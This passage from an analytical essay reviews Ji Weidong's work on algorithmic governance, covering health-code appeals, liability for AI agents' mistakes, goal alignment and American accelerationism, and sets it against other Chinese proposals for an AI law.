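These are mostly questions, and Ji gives few answers detailed enough for an official to follow. Zhang Qingbo's (2025) article on digital government, *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, is more specific. Zhang wants automated systems to inform people of their rights and to pause at set points so that officials can hear from those people. He also argues that people should be able to refuse a purely automated decision, and that agencies should explain their algorithms, audit them and have staff verify the results.

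### A wrong red code

If a woman takes a bus past a market with an outbreak and her phone connects to a mast beside it, her health code may turn red by evening even though she is not infected. She could then miss a hospital appointment the next morning.

She first needs notice that evening of the new colour, how long it will last and where to object. Otherwise she will find out at the hospital door. The authority can give notice even if nobody understands the model, because it only has to report what the system did.

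She also needs a reason, such as "your phone was near the market at 2.10 pm". Officials can easily give one if the system follows a simple rule about places and times. If a model has calculated a score from dozens of databases, they may be able to give her only the score. A program could write a plausible explanation, but it would help her only if it identified what had actually turned the code red.

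If she knows the real reason, she can object effectively by using her bus payment to show that she never got off at the market. Otherwise, she has to guess what to disprove. She could take a test, since the code is supposed to indicate infection risk, but officials might reply that it was too early for the virus to show. A person flagged by predictive policing is worse off, because no test can show that someone was not going to commit a crime.

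Finally, she needs a human reviewer who can look at the bus record and change the colour that night. The review fails if it takes longer than the quarantine, if the reviewer sees only the same red code, or if the reviewer is more afraid of releasing one infected person than of confining a hundred healthy ones. Ji predicted in 2018 that busy judges would come to rely on drafts written by software, and the same prediction applies to busy health officials.

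Some protections remain even if nobody can explain the model. The authority could publish how many people with red codes turned out to be infected, which would show whether the system works in general but not whether it was right about her. A rule could forbid confining anyone on the basis of an unexplained score alone. Liability without fault, which Ji recommended for risks in general in 2010, would let her claim for lost wages without proving what went wrong. But she would still miss her appointment unless the rules let people through for medical care. Liu Deliang mentions a real case in the city of Dandong, where the authorities refused to let a resident with a yellow code leave to see a doctor.

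Liu Deliang also mentions forced red codes in Zhengzhou. If an official changes a code's colour by hand for reasons unrelated to health, explaining the algorithm does not help the victim. The victim needs a record of who made the change, and someone outside that official's chain of command to read it. Ji's question about who controls the people behind the code is most useful in cases like this.

### Platforms, blockchains and the metaverse

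In the 2025 article, Ji extends the argument from governments to companies. Adapting Thomas Hobbes's term for an all-powerful state, he calls a state that rules through data and software an "Algorithmic Leviathan". He thinks such a state would be strongest in alliance with the big online platforms. In a 2026 essay on accelerationism, he describes a similar merging of technology leaders and state power in the United States.

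Ji's Chinese example is Sesame Credit, a scoring system run by the Alibaba group. He writes that a score could affect whether someone could rent a car, stay in a hotel, buy insurance or travel abroad. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court signed an agreement with Sesame Credit so it could use data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts to enforce judgments. Ji's discussion of social credit here covers only this commercial score, and he does not say how many judgments it helped enforce or how often it was wrong.

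He sees a possible counterweight in blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central owner. He argues that people might take back control of their privacy if they could deal with each other directly. This is too optimistic, because anyone can read the transactions on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, and investigators can often work out who made them. Ji does see other problems, such as a few players using bots to dominate everyone else in blockchain games. In 2016, the Chinese city of Guiyang proposed a "sovereign blockchain", which keeps the shared record but adds government supervision.

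Some of the article's factual claims are weak. In a footnote, Ji treats as a revelation Elon Musk's joke that the name of Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, came from Samsung, Toshiba, Nakamichi and Motorola. He also repeats, without a source, the suggestion that AI and bots influenced the result of the 2020 US presidential election. His argument about state power does not rely on either claim, but they are a reason to check his examples before repeating them.

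Ji's book *The Order of the Metaverse* (《元宇宙的秩序》) is named after the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds. In the abstract of a related article, *Interactive Relationship and Law in the Metaverse*, Ji (2025) proposes connecting virtual worlds to ordinary society through code and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. His theory of legal argumentation suggests a difficulty with smart contracts. If a lease were a smart contract, the program could keep a tenant's deposit as soon as somebody recorded that a wall was yellow, before she could mention what the landlord had told her.

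## Policy statements on how AI should be regulated

Ji's policy writing mainly recommends what governments and companies should do about AI. It dates from 2019, when he published 《人工智能开发的理念、法律以及政策》 ("The Ideas, Law and Policy of AI Development") in 东方法学 and Chinese officials were still working mostly on principles. That June, a national expert committee issued *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for New-Generation AI"), with eight headings: harmony and friendliness, fairness, inclusion, privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation and agile governance. Under the first, the committee asked that AI conform to human values and ethics, as if people largely agreed on them.

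In the same issue, Liu Yanhong argued that AI had not challenged the basic doctrines of law, and that lawyers only had to work out how to apply them in new settings. Ji now disagrees, at least about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He calls for timely legislation specifically on agents in *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* ("The Complexity of Governing Agents and Their Control by Law"), a comment of 15 June 2026 for the business news outlet Caixin. He had earlier contributed a chapter, "The Challenges of LLM Behemoths Toward the Leviathan and Legal Order", to WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024), a collection from a body of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. The chapter's title anticipates the "Algorithmic Leviathan" of his 2025 article.

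### The law China has and the law it has discussed

China has so far regulated AI one problem at a time. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), Zhou says that such rules rank low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they can cover and how they can regulate it.

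The State Council's legislative plan for 2023 listed a general AI law for submission to the national legislature, and two groups of academics wrote drafts. DigiChina published an English translation of the earlier one, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhou explains that in the second version of that draft, developers and providers would need a licence for activities on a "negative list". Providers of other services would only have to register them, and only once they had enough users. The rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, would place extra duties on "critical AI", such as systems that seriously affect people's lives or liberty. It also has a chapter on individual rights.

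Neither draft has become law. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reported in December that Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, had reopened the debate with an article in the Communist Party's legal newspaper. Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) still described China's AI rules as scattered across areas of law, with gaps in some places and duplicate supervision in others. Wang wants a single statute. Yao Xu of Fudan University, interviewed in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), prefers "moving fast in small steps". Ji's proposal is compatible with both views, because legislators could pass a law on agents by itself or include it in a general statute.

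### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent to order 40 chairs and it orders 4,000. The supplier has the chairs made before anyone notices. The company that sold the agent built it on another company's model.

According to Shanghai Observer's *人工智能的四个“时代之问”，中国如何作答* (2026), an article by a legal scholar at Tongji University, Chinese courts have consistently held that AI has no legal personality and that responsibility lies with developers, operators and users. The supplier therefore cannot sue the AI agent, but any of these three parties might have to pay.

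Zhang Linghan would generally put liability on whoever builds on a base model, and have the model's maker owe a suitable duty of care. Under this rule, the company that sold the agent would probably pay, unless the model's maker had been careless. Cheng Ying, another contributor to Yang and colleagues' symposium, objects that lawmakers already tend to put liability on service providers, who often have little control over the technology. She wants clearer rules for dividing liability between these providers and the makers of base models, and would exempt open-source models.

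In 2010, long before such agents existed, Ji recommended insurance and liability without fault, which offer another approach. The supplier could then recover the loss without proving why the agent added two zeros. Somebody would still have to decide who buys the insurance. If the café owner always had to buy it, the companies that could fix the agent would have less reason to do so.

### The 2026 keynote

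Ji gave his broadest policy statement in a keynote at Tech Week Shanghai in 2026. UNU Macau published only a summary of it on 26 May, so the wording and choice of examples may not be Ji's.

The keynote starts from the premise that AI is changing faster than the institutions that govern it. The summary supports this with figures from Stanford's AI Index, including corporate investment of $581.7 billion in 2025 and a rise of more than 55% in AI safety incidents that year. The rise in incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may only reflect more people using AI or reporting problems.

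The summary then compares three ways of governing technology. The European Union relies on binding law, which has set global standards but raises costs for smaller companies. The United States prefers flexible rules and voluntary compliance, which have helped innovation but left regulation fragmented and given large technology companies a lot of influence. China combines three basic laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, with more flexible tools such as data exchanges and algorithm registration.

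This is mostly a comparison of data law. The European examples cover data protection, online services and digital markets, and omit the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Under the United States, the summary lists "Data Free Flow with Trust", which Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, launched in 2019. This may be the summariser's mistake, since Ji taught in Japan for eighteen years and presumably knows where the initiative came from.

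The summary also lists drawbacks of the European and American models but none of the Chinese one. It could have included Wang's complaint about gaps and duplication, or a more serious criticism from Angela Zhang (2024), then at the University of Hong Kong. She argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state wants growth. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but that regulation could fall behind and lead to accidents or even disasters.

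Ji proposes dividing governance among governments, companies and international organisations. Governments would set binding minimum rules, including safety thresholds for sending data abroad, and hold companies accountable for their algorithms. They would also work with companies on test environments and audits. Companies would build the rules into their products and internal checks, using technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. International organisations would harmonise standards and help countries recognise one another's certificates.

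The division is sensible, but it doesn't provide for disagreement. If China certifies a medical system and France refuses to accept the certificate, somebody has to decide whether France has a good reason. A patient harmed by the system also needs somewhere to complain. Ji's theory of procedure deals with both problems, so it is strange that the summary mentions no hearing or appeal.

Ji calls AI governance a marathon because the legal and corporate systems of the Industrial Revolution took decades to stabilise. His Caixin comment a few weeks later is more urgent. The two positions are consistent if countries can regulate AI agents quickly at home while negotiating slowly with each other, but agents that work across borders will test that arrangement early.

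### Whether goal alignment avoids the problem of values

Ji's most distinctive argument in the keynote is that moral values, social norms and political traditions differ too much between civilisations for one global ethical framework to work. He thinks imposing one would be conceptually fragile and would cause political conflict. He therefore wants governance to aim at "goal alignment", which means making AI systems predictable, auditable and controllable without first agreeing on a universal set of moral values.

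He has a point, because countries can agree on some safeguards for different reasons. A government that cares mainly about public order and one that cares mainly about privacy could both want agents to keep accurate logs and stop when an authorised person shuts them down.

The difficulty is in the word "authorised". For example, an AI assistant might arrange meetings for a campaign group, and the police might ask for a list of the people who attended one. Engineers could build the assistant to hand over the list whenever the police ask, or only when a court orders it. Both versions are predictable because they follow a fixed rule, auditable because they record each request, and controllable, though by different people. An engineer can't choose between them without taking a view on how much power the police should have over citizens.

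Deciding who controls the system and for what purpose therefore involves value judgments. Chinese policy already treats control as an ethical matter. The government's 2021 *新一代人工智能伦理规范* ("Ethical Norms for New-Generation AI") lists controllability and trustworthiness among six basic ethical requirements, along with fairness and privacy. The keynote summary ends with the hope that governance will preserve "human agency", which is also a moral aim.

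Ji could reply that he promised only to do without a universal set of values, not without values altogether. Each country could choose its own controllers while all countries shared the technical standards. This would work for a system that stays in one country. But if the campaign group has members in two countries with different rules on police access, the assistant can follow only one country's rules for any given list.

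Ji's older work on procedural justice contains a better answer. Procedural justice also aims to let people who disagree about values accept a decision, but Ji openly defends the moral commitments behind it, such as hearing both sides. An AI system can be auditable and controllable without meeting any of these commitments. Goal alignment would be closer to his theory of law if it included a right for affected people to object, though some governments would then find it harder to accept.

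### Accelerationism and American policy

In his June 2026 essay on accelerationism, which began as a talk at a University of Hong Kong forum in October 2025, Ji discusses people who want fewer restraints on technology. The essay combines a history of ideas with an interpretation of American politics, and the history is stronger.

Ji separates humanists, who think machines cannot reproduce human intuition, feeling and experience, from people who think machines could do anything humans do and might replace them. He finds two opposite views of law in the second group. One favours strict regulation of AI research. The other, accelerationism, favours speeding up technological and economic change even if existing institutions break down. Ji says little about the supporters of strict regulation because so much has already been written about them. Placing them all in the second group is odd, since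 many humanists also want strict regulation. Ji himself would keep judicial discretion in human hands, partly because of what he thinks machines lack.

The main accelerationist Ji discusses is the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land argued that capitalism and technology drive each other forward, and he wanted to push this process until the existing social order dissolved. Accelerationists later split. On the left, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argued in 2013 that capitalism was holding technology back and that faster progress could serve social change.

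Land moved to the right and took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer and blogger. Yarvin calls the universities, media and elites that spread democratic values "the Cathedral". He and Land would replace democracy with "neo-cameralism", named after the administrative doctrine of eighteenth-century Prussia. A chief executive would run the state like a company, guided by market signals and perhaps algorithms rather than public opinion, and people could leave but not vote.

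Ji calls this "corporatized tyranny" and sees a paradox in its mixture of extreme libertarianism and enlightened despotism. The right to leave is supposed to resolve the paradox, but it offers little to people who can't afford to move or can't get another state to admit them.

So far Ji has mostly described other people's views, but he himself judges that accelerationism entered the centre of American power in January 2025, when Donald Trump began a second term. He cites the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk promoted as a way to cut two trillion dollars of spending, and the dismissal of more than 1,300 State Department staff. He also mentions that Yarvin attended an inauguration party and that Vice President JD Vance praised Yarvin's ideas.

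This shows that Yarvin had admirers near the president, but not that his ideas caused the policies, because American conservatives wanted a smaller bureaucracy long before he began blogging. Ji also cites Trump's pardon of Ross Ulbricht, founder of the illegal online market Silk Road. Ji places the pardon after the State Department dismissals of July 2025, but Trump issued it in January, after promising libertarian voters during the campaign that he would free Ulbricht.

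Ji ends by asking whether the union of technology leaders and state power is the mark of a "Washington Consensus 2.0". The original Washington Consensus was a set of free-market reforms that economists and officials in Washington recommended to Latin American countries in the late 1980s. Ji poses the idea as a question in both the title and the final sentence, so it is better read as a suggestion than a finding.

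As a sign of accelerationist influence, Ji cites the House of Representatives' approval in May 2025 of H.R.1, a large budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. He omits that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove that provision, which did not become law. This counts against part of his account. His two other examples, an action plan and a legislative framework, are White House documents, which show the administration's position but not whether Congress would accept it.

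The administration then became less permissive as well. In an endnote, Ji acknowledges that US agencies began to intervene after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The intervention went much further in June, the month his essay appeared. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The keynote's description of a country that relies on voluntary compliance is therefore also out of date.

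Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese commentary from September, likewise finds that Washington is adjusting its long-standing hands-off policy. Zhou says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pressed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", although Ji names its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the technology leaders who are merging with the state. The government and the companies are becoming more entangled, but in these cases the government is giving the orders, which is nearly the opposite of corporate rule.

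Ji could also have applied the idea to China. He notes that Land and Yarvin admire Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai, and that Land moved to Shanghai and seems to have seen a way forward in its skyscrapers and smart-city projects. In 2020 Ji had warned about "machine bureaucracy" in China. A reader might reasonably ask how that differs from a state run by algorithms instead of public opinion, but the essay criticizes only Washington.

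### Regulating by capability instead of by risk

Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University, who spoke at the same forum, offers a more practical proposal for a Chinese AI law. In *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* ("China's AI Legislation: From Preventing Risk to Seeking Fit"), Sun (2026) argues that lawmakers should ask whether a system's ability to act (能) and its judgment (智) suit the task (事) it performs, rather than start from a list of everything that might go wrong.

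The Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, combines the first two. Sun thinks the main danger comes from systems that can do a lot but understand too little. A highly autonomous model that nobody can explain may be tolerable in a game but not in medical diagnosis. A less capable system could be acceptable in a hospital if its limits are clear and its reasons are understandable.

Sun would therefore set different priorities for different fields. In courts and schools, judgment should come before efficiency. In medicine, driving and military use, systems would have to meet standards for both. In finance and public administration, audits, fair procedure and protection against discrimination would come first. In media and industry, efficiency could take priority as long as companies respected copyright, accuracy and workers' rights.

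Sun's case against lists of risks is partly statistical. Sun says people commit a "conjunction fallacy" when they imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and runaway superintelligence all arriving together, since several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them is alone. That is correct, but a regulator also has to worry about any one of them happening. If there were ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all ten happening would be one in ten billion, but the chance of at least one happening would be about 65%.

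Sun also criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying systems mainly by field of use and effect on rights, with too little attention to capability. This is only partly fair because, as Cheng Ying explains in Yang and colleagues' symposium, the Act also singles out general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the EU identifies these largely by their capabilities. Sun's own scheme still needs a way to measure judgment. Sun suggests testing whether a system can reason, explain itself, transfer what it has learned to new settings and correct its own mistakes, but doesn't specify what counts as passing any of these tests.

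Sun and Ji largely agree on courts, since both would keep people in charge of value judgments. Ji wants AI to be auditable because countries disagree about morality. Sun's reason is that nobody can directly verify whether a machine understands what it is doing. This is a better reason because it would hold even in a country where everyone shared the same values.
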